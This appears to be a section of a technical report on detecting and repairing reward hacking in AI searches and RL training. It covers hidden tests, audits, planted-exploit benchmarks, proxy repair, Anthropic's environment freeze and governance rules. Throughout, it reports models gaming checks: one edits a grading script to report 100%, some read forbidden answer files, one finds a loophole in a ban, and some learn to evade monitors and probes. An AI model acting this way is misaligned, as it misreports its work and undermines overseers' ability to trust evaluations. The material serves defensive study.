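Yu and colleagues save a copy of the scoring files before each edit and restore them afterwards, so no change to them can affect the evaluation. When they removed this protection in a separate test, the agent edited the grading script to report 100% on everything. A robustness criterion should therefore cover the scoring files as well as the score.

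### Agreement under a second evaluator

Hidden tests often come from the same people and procedure as the visible ones, so both sets can share a flaw. An independently built evaluator reduces this risk. For a program that cleans customer records, a second team could use only the specification to write checks that need no stored answers, such as whether every customer in the raw data appears exactly once in the clean table.

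Engineers should record the disagreement rate, which is the share of accepted candidates that the second evaluator rejects. If the original tests accept 50 programs and the second evaluator rejects four of them, the rate is 8%. Engineers can then read those four programs to find out which evaluator was wrong.

The value of a second evaluator depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the original's. If each misses 20% of exploits and the misses are independent, only 4% of exploits get past both. If both miss the same exploits, 20% still get through, and the two evaluators agree on all of them.

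It therefore helps if the second evaluator works differently from the first. *EvilGenie* compared held-out tests, language models acting as judges, and software that detects edits to test files, and found the judges highly effective. A judge reads the code, whereas a test only runs it, so the two are likely to make different mistakes. However, Yu and colleagues warn that a judge from the same model family as the agent may share its blind spots. If the agent wrongly took an edit to be general, such a judge may do the same.

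### Stability under small changes to the tasks

Engineers can also change details that should not affect whether an answer is correct. They might rename the customers, shuffle the rows or move every date forward by a week. These changes should break a program that recognises particular test files, but not one that actually cleans data. Engineers then record the share of candidates that pass the original tasks but fail the altered copies.

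Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, applied this test to logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, states which trains go east, and asks for a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, and an ordinary checker accepted the list because it gave the right answer for every train. The researchers then renamed all the trains and cars, left their colours and other properties unchanged, and checked the same answer again, so that only a general rule would still pass.

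Models trained by reinforcement learning against automatic checkers, including the GPT-5 family, produced such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. Of the 498 cases, 458 came from the harder half of the 20 difficulty levels. GPT-5 mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule, which a hurried reader could have mistaken for a real one, but testing with the renamed puzzle exposed these lists as well as the plain ones.

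This test only detects dependence on the details that engineers change, so a program that relies on row order will still pass if they only change names. Programs that don't rely on such details can also fail for unrelated reasons, such as a bug in handling leap years, so engineers should first run the altered tasks on a program they trust. The results of Helff and colleagues also come from a single family of puzzles.

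A stricter version of this test is whether somebody else can reproduce the result. In one experiment in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave AI agents that build machine-learning models direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data.

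For each checkpoint, another model summarised the strategy in at most 128 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data. The fresh agents fell clearly short of the original result at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64. This check needs no extra hidden data, but it only suits strategies that fit into a short description, which rules out large programs.

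### An audit of the highest scorers

In an audit, a person or an AI model reads the code and logs of selected candidates to look for exploits. The audit should sample the top scorers because the search returns one of them and exploits that raise the score are concentrated among them.

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, of which 50 contain an exploit, and 40 of those 50 are among the 100 highest scorers. A random audit of 300 candidates has about a 22% chance of finding no exploits. Even a perfect estimate of the overall rate, 0.5%, would be misleading, since the rate among the top 100 is 40%. An audit of those 100 candidates would find the problem.

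Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They examined the top 10% of submissions separately, because those were likely to be the most adapted to the public test data. In the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, this group showed the strongest statistical signs of a mismatch between public and private scores, although the differences were small.

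If engineers audit 300 runs and find no exploits, they can be 95% confident that the exploit rate is below about 1%, but they have not proved that it is zero. This assumes that the audit catches every exploit in the runs it examines. If a share p of runs contain an exploit, the chance of finding none in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. For a clean audit of any size, the 95% upper limit on the exploit rate is approximately three divided by the number of runs audited.

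The table gives the 95% upper bound on the exploit rate, p, after an audit of 300 runs. Real audits miss some exploits. If an audit catches only 60% of them, the chance of finding none becomes (1 − 0.6p)³⁰⁰, and the bound after 300 clean runs rises from about 1% to about 1.7%. Reducing it to 1% would take 498 clean runs.

| Exploits found | Audit catches all exploits | Audit catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
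| 0 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 3.5% |

These bounds apply to the group that engineers sampled. If they want a bound for winning programs, they need to randomly sample the winners of many separate runs. Three hundred versions from one run share most of their code, so they provide much less evidence than the winners of 300 independent runs.

A 60% catch rate is realistic for an AI auditor. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested language models on 517 coding sessions, 249 of them clean. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 63%, which is not itself a catch rate because the measure penalises false alarms as well as missed exploits. It scored only 45% when it judged each session alone, so auditors should compare several runs of the same task. The models had more trouble with exploits that depended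 on the meaning of the task than with those visible in the form of the code, whereas human reviewers handled both well.

### Planted exploits as a way to calibrate an audit

To estimate an audit's catch rate, engineers need runs in which they already know whether an exploit occurred. They can create such runs by planting exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* introduced this method with text-based games, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) extended it to 89 realistic command-line tasks.

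The researchers added a folder named "admin" to each task, containing the reference solution and the tests used for grading. Software recorded every time an agent read or changed these files, so nobody had to judge from the transcript whether it had done so. Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table shows how often the models used the planted files under three of those sets.

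| Model | No warning | General warning against exploits | Explicit ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The middle column is probably the most relevant to a real search, because developers can only warn an agent in general terms about exploits they don't know about. The warning roughly halved the rate for four models but did not reduce it for Gemini. Agents also used the planted files more often on harder tasks. In one run with the explicit ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instructions forbade reading the files but not running them.

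Some recorded accesses were not attempts to cheat. The folder's description gave the files' purpose but included no instruction to leave them alone. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user, and offered to redo the work without them. But the monitoring covered only the planted files, so an agent that found a different exploit counted as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds on reward hacking.

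An exploit rate also depends heavily on which kinds of exploit are available. The researchers ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of those tasks, compared with at most 2% on EvilGenie. A low exploit rate in one environment is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

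To calibrate an audit, engineers could give the auditor the transcripts without the file-access records. The agents used the planted files in 359 of the 2,183 completed runs, so an auditor who identified 215 of those runs would have a catch rate of 60%. A small calibration set leaves the catch rate much less certain. If an auditor catches 30 of 50 planted exploits, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 47%. At 47%, 300 clean runs give an upper bound of 2.1% on the exploit rate, compared with 1.7% at 60%.

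An audit calibrated only on cases like opening a forbidden folder will look better than it is, because those cases are easy to see in a transcript. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) offers more varied material. It includes 3,632 successful runs from more than 40,000 trials in which agents were asked to find exploits, with edited versions for testing detectors.

Yu and colleagues designed a set of cases, graded by difficulty, for auditing code changes. The easiest cases name a benchmark task, harder ones branch on features that happen to coincide in the search tasks, and the hardest follow a policy that sounds reasonable but works only on those tasks. They also included harmless changes that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.

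Engineers can also ask agents to attack the evaluator. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks in which three leading models looked for exploits without seeing the scoring code. They succeeded on 22% of the tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, an earlier release of the benchmark that Roth and colleagues adapted. These figures measure how many tasks have an exploitable flaw, not how often agents exploit one unprompted.

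### How hidden tests wear out

Hidden tests become less reliable once their results influence what the search tries next, because later candidates may fit them by chance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits this without any skill at the task. The attacker submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 200 hidden questions and 40 random submissions, the vote scores about 60% on those questions, although its true accuracy is still 50%.

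Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so participants learn nothing from small fluctuations. On an ordinary leaderboard with n hidden examples, the error after k submissions can grow in proportion to √(k/n), but with the Ladder it is at most proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary figure by ten and the Ladder's by only 1.26. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's own system, so the protection had little downside.

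The protection weakens if many searches share one hidden set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of hidden data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. By the same reasoning, a company running ten parallel searches against the same hidden tests may need about ten times as many.

In practice, reusing a test set has often caused much less overfitting than the theory allows. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public scores that participants saw throughout 120 Kaggle competitions with the private scores that Kaggle withheld until the end. Some competitions had up to 35,000 submissions, yet the researchers found little sign of overfitting, and even among the top submissions the effect was typically below one percentage point. The main exceptions had very small test sets or a public set that differed systematically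 from the private one. The researchers also questioned whether limits on reusing test data make machine learning more reliable.

However, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found such overfitting in about 40% of automated searches for model settings. Roelofs and colleagues also suggest using at least about 10,000 test examples, while many coding projects have a few hundred tests. Their finding is good evidence that repeated use of a large random test set does little damage, but it does not cover an agent working against 200 hidden tests.

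Overfitting also depends on the kind of feedback agents receive. Across eight datasets, Bertran and colleagues saw no overfitting when agents received only a numerical validation score. The serious overfitting came when agents could read the validation data and were instructed to exploit it. They also tried a version of the Ladder that reported only whether each model had improved on the best so far. On all eight datasets, agents with this feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw the full score. Engineers can therefore restrict feedback from hidden tests to yes or no, probably without slowing the search much.

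### How often engineers may use the hidden tests

The method behind Bertran and colleagues' guarantee also implies a limit on the number of uses. Suppose engineers choose a program without knowing the hidden tests, then score it on n of them. The program's true pass rate is the rate it would achieve on an unlimited supply of similar tests. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the hidden score differs from the true pass rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

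If feedback from the hidden tests could lead the search to any of N programs, the chance that the score is misleading for at least one of them is at most N times as large. To keep this chance below δ, engineers need

N ≤ (δ/2) × e^(2nε²)

The value of N depends on the information the search receives at each gate. If engineers reveal only pass or fail and end the search at the first pass, a program reaches a gate only if every earlier answer was a fail. Only one sequence of answers can therefore lead to each gate, so N equals T after T uses of the hidden tests. If the search instead continues after a pass, each answer doubles the number of possible sequences, and N can be as large as 2^T − 1.

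The table shows how many uses this allows with 95% confidence.

| Hidden tests | Margin of error (ε) | Uses if the search ends at the first pass | Uses if the search always continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 points | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 12 points | 7 | 3 |
| 200 | 15 points | 202 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 33 | 5 |

Engineers should choose the margin before the search and add it to the pass rate they need. If they need a true pass rate of 80%, have 200 hidden tests and plan up to seven gates, stopping at the first pass, they should require a hidden score of at least 92%. All searches that use the same hidden tests must share the limit of seven gates.

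The rule is cautious because it covers the worst case. Bertran and colleagues give a sharper formula that cuts the margin by up to half when pass rates are far from 50%. The differences they observed between validation and held-out scores were smaller still, at no more than 1.9 points. But the rule holds only if the search receives nothing more than a single yes or no. If engineers tell the agent which hidden tests failed, those tests are no longer hidden, and the next gate needs new ones.

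## When to repair the proxy before searching further

Once hidden tests or an audit expose an exploit, engineers can repair the proxy before continuing, or keep searching and discard the candidates that use the exploit. A repair takes time and money away from the search, and a careless repair can block legitimate solutions. Continuing the search avoids this delay, but it may keep finding the exploit because the score still rewards it.

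### What each option adds to the target

Suppose the budget has N rounds left. Each round adds g to the target with the present proxy and would add h with a repaired one, and the repair costs as much as c rounds. Repairing first is better if

(N − c) × h > N × g

With 30 rounds left and a repair that takes five, the repair must make each later round more than 1.2 times as productive. With six rounds left, only one would remain after the repair, and it would have to add more than all six would have added without it. If later searches will use the same proxy for another 100 rounds, raising the gain per round by about 5% is enough to justify the repair.

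Engineers can estimate g from recent gains in the hidden score. They can't observe h in advance, but the gain per round before the exploit appeared gives a rough upper estimate, since genuine gains usually slow down. If the search now selects the exploit every round, g is close to zero, and almost any repair that restores progress is worthwhile.

A repair may also need much less data than a new proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, studied four simulated tasks whose rewards had known flaws. In one, a traffic simulation, the reward was average vehicle speed, and self-driving cars learned to block a slip road so that no other vehicles could join the motorway. The researchers collected preferences between runs of the policy trained on the flawed reward and runs of a reference policy, then used these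 preferences to learn a correction to the reward. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high and leaves the others unchanged where possible.

This method matched or outperformed every alternative tested, and it needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The repaired reward could also train new policies from different random starting points, so later searches benefited too. Training for longer than during the repair gave the same or better results in the traffic task and a pandemic simulation, but eventually made performance worse in a simulation of insulin treatment. Engineers should therefore trust a repair only up to the optimisation pressure at which they tested it. The preferences in these experiments came from the true reward function, so the cost of collecting human judgements is still unknown.

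### Conditions for repairing first

Repair should come first when engineers have confirmed the exploit, the exploit earns more than honest work, and its effects persist in the search.

Confirming an exploit matters because a gap between visible and hidden scores can also come from chance or unfinished engineering. Engineers can do this by reading the candidate's code and finding inputs on which it fails but a legitimate solution would pass. Otherwise, they may spend the budget changing a sound test.

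A repair to the proxy can work without making exploits impossible, as long as honest work earns more reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, so a successful exploit earned 3.5. The researchers then simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time, with random errors. An exploit now earned 0.8 on average, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25, even though the monitor wrongly penalised a tenth of the correct answers.

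Engineers can also make honest work more rewarding by choosing easier problems. Without a monitor, the exploit took over in every run on hard problems but in only 60% of runs on easier ones.

Whether an exploit affects later results depends on the search method. In best-of-n sampling, engineers can discard an answer that uses an exploit and take the next best one, since nothing carries over to the next question. In an evolutionary search, the exploit stays in the pool of programs, and the search may build on it. In reinforcement learning, each rewarded exploit changes the model's weights, so delaying the repair increases the damage.

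Continuing the search is reasonable if the exploit is rare, easy to recognise and simple to remove, or if too little of the budget remains for a repair to be worthwhile. It is also reasonable when engineers have not confirmed an exploit and the hidden score is still rising. A widening gap between the proxy score and the hidden score does not justify a repair on its own.

### The trust-region rule

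Trust-region optimisation, a family of methods for finding better values of a function that takes a lot of resources to measure, has a formal rule for a similar choice. *Powell-Style Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization with Complexity Guarantees* (Chaudhry, Scheinberg and Sun, 2026) analyses a version based on methods that the mathematician M. J. D. Powell pioneered in the 1990s. The method measures the true function at a few points and fits a model that is easy to evaluate. This model is the proxy, and the method relies on it only within a limited distance of the current best point, called the trust region.

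In each round, the method finds the point in the region that the model rates best, measures the true function there, and calculates

ratio = actual improvement / improvement predicted by the model

As *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (2026) explains, a ratio near one means that the model agrees well with the true function, and a ratio near zero means that it predicts poorly. Users fix a threshold for the ratio before the search starts, and the method then follows these rules:

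- If the ratio reaches the threshold, and the model's slope is steep enough for a region of that size, accept the step and enlarge the region.
- If the step fails this test and the model may be inaccurate in the region, reject the step, keep the region the same size and improve the model.
- If the step fails although the model is known to be accurate there, reject the step and shrink the region.

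The method thus checks the proxy before it restricts the search. It counts the model as accurate if its error is at most a constant times the square of the region's radius, with a similar limit on the error in its slope. Halving the radius therefore cuts the largest possible error to a quarter, while the predicted gain falls only by about half. If the predicted gain is 8 and the error is at most 6, the ratio of actual to predicted gain could be as low as 0.25. After halving, the predicted gain is about 4 and the error is at most 1.5, so the ratio is at least about 0.63. Shrinking the region is guaranteed to help in this way only if the model is accurate.

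A firm could apply the same rule to an agent that improves its invoice-reading program. The trust region becomes the number of edits the agent may make before the next check. The predicted improvement is the gain on the visible tests, and the actual improvement is the gain on 2,000 fresh invoices, which the firm runs through both the old and new versions. The firm sets the threshold at 0.5 before the search.

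| Batch | Edits allowed | Visible gain | Hidden gain | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 points | 8 points | 0.80 | Accept, allow 20 edits |
| 2 | 20 | 12 points | 1 point | 0.08 | Reject, repair the tests |
| 3 | 20 | 6 points | 5 points | 0.83 | Accept, allow 40 edits |
| 4 | 40 | 5 points | 0.5 points | 0.10 | Reject, allow 20 edits |
| 5 | 20 | 3 points | 2 points | 0.67 | Accept |

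After batch 2, the engineers read the code and find that the program recognises the layouts of the test invoices. They return to the version from batch 1, add invoices with other layouts to the visible tests, and keep the limit of 20 edits between checks. After batch 4, the ratio is almost as low, but an audit finds no fault in the tests. The agent has probably fitted many small changes to quirks of the visible invoices, so the engineers halve the limit.

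The ratio becomes unreliable when the predicted gain is small. If the old and new versions give different results on 5% of invoices, the hidden gain has a standard error of about 0.5 points with 2,000 invoices and 1.6 points with 200. For batch 5, the ratio's standard error would be about 0.17 with 2,000 invoices and 0.53 with 200, which is too large to tell success from failure. In a related result, Chaudhry and colleagues prove that errors in measuring the true function limit how close to an optimum their method is guaranteed to get.

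The comparison is also weak because the theory assumes a smooth function, where small steps cause only small unexpected changes, but a single edit can add a table of stored answers. Allowing fewer edits gives little protection against this kind of exploit, which is another reason to check the tests first.

### Why a repair may need a rollback

Repairing the score does not remove what the search has already learned from the flawed version. In a code search, engineers can delete the exploit and the programs that inherited it, then rescore the rest. They can't do the same with a model's weights, so they may have to restore an earlier copy of the model.

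Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated proxy repair with a small language model. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences between the current model's answers, retrained the proxy reward model and optimised the language model again. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges. The gap between the proxy's scores and the larger model's narrowed when they trained the proxy on all the preferences collected so far and restarted the language model from its original version each round. Most methods improved little after the third round.

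The starting point for each round made a large difference. Restarting from the original language model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest version, the model over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, even though they kept retraining the reward model. Its average score from the larger reward model did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The researchers blame this partly on the long optimisation, which had reduced the variety of the model's answers. Starting from a blend of earlier and later versions worked better on average, but did not fix the runs with the worst over-optimisation.

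Going back to the original model also discards progress that didn't come from the exploit, and Wolf and colleagues note that it limits how far training can go. Restarting from the last checkpoint before the exploit appeared is better, if engineers have saved one. The amount of progress lost then depends mainly on how quickly they notice the problem.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback of this kind. In February 2026, the company saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview with RL. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It had learned to do this in environments (tasks with their tools and scoring rules) whose prompts did mention one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive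 disclaimers and caveats.

Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared. It also changed the environments so that the model would not relearn it. Both steps were necessary, because the old environments would have kept rewarding the behaviour after a rollback, and changing the environments alone would have left it in the weights.

Anthropic had been building tools to detect such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, after noticing only late in training that the model tended to hack rewards. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. But by spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Each flagged environment needed a human decision, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also found that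 some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide how it actually reasons.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. One group of teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while each environment's owners tested and fixed it. Rewards and environments now had to meet an agreed specification. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and pass a new certification before it could enter another training run.

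Some flaws still got past the new process. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Other flaws went undetected. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, but who may dismiss one is also a governance question. In the summer, after security incidents during evaluations, it also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks to add real-time monitoring, designed to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

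The freeze is a good example of a repair that benefits more than one search, because a flawed environment can affect every run that uses it. But Anthropic does not report how much reward hacking fell afterwards. It suspects that its work on environments prevented more serious problems, and its experiment with 80 flawed environments supports the view that leaving such flaws in place is dangerous. We cannot tell from either whether a month was the right length for the freeze.

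Xiaomi, a Chinese technology company, has a similar process for its language model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the developers prepare environments before training, have agents look for exploits in them, and audit training throughout. One common flaw in coding tasks was that building a project with the reference solution could leave behind files that revealed the answer. The agents found many exploits that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up did not cover.

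### Repair loops without human engineers

Human review was a bottleneck at Anthropic, so researchers have tried to automate repairs. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes its own medical tasks, each with a rubric (a weighted list of points that an answer should include or avoid), and then trains a model on the rubric scores. When a model wrote tasks and rubrics without this repair process, nearly 99% of them could be exploited, often because an answer could earn credit by mentioning a topic without saying anything useful about it.

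Before a task is used for training, an adversary model reads its rubric and writes an exploit, an answer intended to score highly while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer does not outscore the exploit by at least 0.20, the system revises the task and rubric. It adds a positive criterion only if the honest answer meets it and the exploit does not, and a negative criterion only if the reverse is true. The adversary then attacks again, and the system keeps the revision only if the exploit's lead has shrunk. After at most two rounds of repair, the task enters training even if the adversary can still beat the rubric.

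After repair, the exploit's average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01, and the share of tasks on which the honest answer was ahead rose from 0.1% to 33%. Only 22% of the tasks reached the required margin, so requiring every rubric to reach it would have discarded the rest, although every repaired task had improved.

The system also repaired rubrics during training, when the model had found an exploit of its own. In 247 of 293 such cases, the adversary found a new exploit after the first patch, which a second round patched. If every patch left the same 84% chance of a new exploit, a rubric would need about six patches on average before an attack failed.

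The trained model still improved. On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.424 after training on tasks generated without revision or repair. Letting the system revise its instructions for writing tasks and rubrics raised the score to 0.506, and adding the adversary and its repairs raised it to 0.533. Most of the gain came from better instructions rather than from repairing individual rubrics.

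Dai and colleagues also found that average training rewards on the same tasks fell from 0.71 to 0.55 after patching. Such a drop is normal because a successful repair removes undeserved reward. Engineers should rescore earlier candidates with the repaired proxy before comparing them with new ones. Otherwise, a candidate that exploited the old proxy may still appear to be the best.

A badly designed repair can also lower scores by rejecting good work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a loop that guards against this. The system first moves the scoring code into a separate workspace that the agent cannot change. A "hacker" model with full access to the scoring code then looks for exploits, and a "fixer" model proposes a patch for each one. The system accepts a patch only if a reviewer finds that it has not weakened the checks or changed the task,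 all the known legitimate solutions still pass, and a fresh model can still solve the task without hints.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker model, did the attacking and repairing. The researchers then told the stronger Claude Opus 5 to cheat on 102 command-line tasks, and separately measured how often it solved them honestly.

| Stage | Successful attacks | Successful attacks with the scoring code visible | Honest attempts that passed |
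|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Scoring code separated | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separating the scoring code brought the largest improvement and required no search for individual exploits. Further repairs had diminishing returns. The last ten rounds lowered the success rate by only one point for attackers who couldn't see the scoring code and by nearly ten points for those who could. Even after those rounds, most attacks by attackers who could see the code succeeded. Developers should therefore estimate how much a future model is likely to know about the scoring code before they decide when to stop repairing it.

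Repairing repeatedly also worked better than making a single large repair. When the system collected up to 15 attacks in advance and then repaired them all at once, with the same acceptance checks, 24.5% of attacks still succeeded. A collection fixed in advance misses exploits that become attractive only after the first repair.

The acceptance checks were essential. Without them, successful attacks fell further, to 7.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. A repair without these checks would make the score look more secure but lead the next search to avoid some correct solutions. In one task, a patch passed all 11 replays of known solutions but blocked a legitimate solution that nobody had tried. The fresh model's attempt exposed the mistake, and the fixer corrected it.

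### The case for filtering instead

The alternative is to leave the score alone and remove exploits as they appear. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary search system that does this. After Vesper scores a program, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs it flags as exploits cannot become parents of later programs.

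One advantage of this policy is that the search never has to pause. A mistaken flag also loses only one program, whereas a mistaken repair can block a whole class of solutions. The second agent can catch exploits that the test writers didn't know about. In an evolutionary search, a program removed early leaves almost no descendants, so the search doesn't need a rollback.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the problem of placing 26 circles in a square to maximise the sum of their radii. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the second agent flagged 7.8% of programs, or 16.6% when the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none with the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. When the researchers turned detection off, some of the stronger model's programs reported scores above ten billion, although the best known solutions score about 2.636.

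However, detection did not lead to better solutions. With the stronger model and no database, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without detection, after the researchers removed every score above 3. With the database, the best score was slightly lower with detection than without it. The inspections also used part of the fixed budget, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs. The weaker model produced no exploits, so detection only used up budget, and the best scores were lower with it. Each setting had only two runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

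The cutoff at 3 worked because mathematicians already know roughly what a good score looks like. Building it into the evaluator would be a very easy repair, and on this problem it would catch much of what the filter catches. A filter is more useful where an exploit's score looks plausible, but the filter's mistakes are then harder to notice.

### Whether filtering favours the exploits it misses

A filter that influences selection becomes part of what the search optimises. Suppose Vesper's second agent catches 95% of exploits. In the runs with the database, it flagged 92 programs on average, so about five more would have got past it. If those five score higher than the honest programs, the search will select them as parents, and their descendants may inherit the exploits the agent missed.

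The risk is greater in reinforcement learning, where the model can learn which exploits get through. Wong and colleagues compared realistic monitors with simulated ones that made random errors. The simulated monitors suppressed exploits as well or better, even when they were less accurate before training. A realistic monitor tends to miss the same kinds of exploit each time, so the model can learn to use them, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn. The model's learned evasions also reduced the accuracy of monitors not used in its training. When one monitor's accuracy fell by 43% during training, the accuracy of three others fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs.

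The researchers also compared penalising flagged answers to screening them out of training. Some of their monitors were probes, which read a model's internal activity. Penalties taught the model to change that activity in ways that misled the probe. Screening prevented this, but exploits the probe already tended to miss still spread. Screening brought no benefit when the monitors were language models.

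This is strong evidence that filtering can select for exploits the filter misses, although it comes from one small model. Monitoring may still be useful. In another environment, the model writing short biographies learned to invent facts because the reward favoured detail. A simple language-model monitor did not reduce this behaviour, but a more capable monitor with a lower flagging threshold, combined with easier tasks, fully suppressed it. Wong and colleagues still conclude that monitoring is "not a substitute for careful environment design".

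### Whether repair ever ends

Repair has a similar weakness, since a search against the repaired score will favour whatever exploits the repair missed. With 247 new exploits in 293 patched cases, it is unrealistic to wait until no exploit remains. But counting exploits understates how well repair works, because in that system the adversary could beat a rubric even when its answer scored below the honest one, which had to win by a clear margin. A repair that reduces an exploit's advantage from 0.43 to almost nothing removes most of the incentive to use it, even if the adversary can always write another.

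Repair therefore needs its own stopping rule. A sufficiency threshold could require honest work to score higher than the best attack found with a fixed amount of effort. A futility rule could end repairs when several consecutive rounds have barely reduced the success of new attacks. Both automated systems also have a budget cap, which is two rounds for the medical rubrics and 15 for the command-line tasks. At the cap, engineers can resume the search with a better proxy and a measured estimate of the remaining risk.

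The main advantage of a successful repair is that it lowers an exploit's reward in every later search that uses the repaired proxy. A filter leaves that reward unchanged, so each new search can rediscover the exploit and the filter has to catch it again. Filtering is therefore most useful in short searches, for exploits that are easy to recognise, and as a temporary measure while engineers prepare a repair.

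Using both together is sensible, provided that engineers keep some hidden tests out of both as an independent check.

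## Governance criteria and the case for fixing thresholds in advance

A company can set a sensible ceiling on the gap and still continue the search after the gap exceeds it. Performance and robustness criteria only work if somebody applies them, and the people best placed to apply them often want the search to succeed. *Governance criteria* are conditions on how people make the decision, such as who controls the tests and who may change a threshold.

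### Five conditions on the decision process

Someone who does not run the search should own the proxy and have sole authority to change it. Otherwise, people who need a high score can get one by making the tests easier. Suppose a program passes 188 of 200 tests, or 94%. If the search team deletes 8 of the 12 failed tests as unreliable, the same program passes 97.9% of the remaining tests. Some of the deleted tests may be unreliable, but the search team should not decide which ones are.

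The team should record the thresholds, the tests they apply to and the number of cases before the search starts. A team that agreed only on "about 95%" can later decide that 93.8% is close enough.

A reviewer outside the search team should have the power to stop the search. If the reviewer can only advise, the company may still use the program after the reviewer has correctly identified an exploit. Companies find this independence hard to arrange. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, gives the final decision on development and deployment to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The same officer proposes changes to the policy and decides how to interpret it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, need to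 approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. The trust can also request an outside review of a report, but the reviewers can only comment.

People also need a log of every change to the criteria and every *waiver*, which is permission to go ahead even though a result has failed a criterion. Each waiver may look harmless alone, so without a log nobody notices how many there have been. At Anthropic, for example, a log could have shown how often reviewers dismissed correct flags about flawed training environments. Anthropic does keep a public log of its safety goals, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which preserves the original wording and target date of each goal the company has completed or substantially changed. One entry records that the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards on 6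 October 2026, ahead of its 1 January 2027 target.

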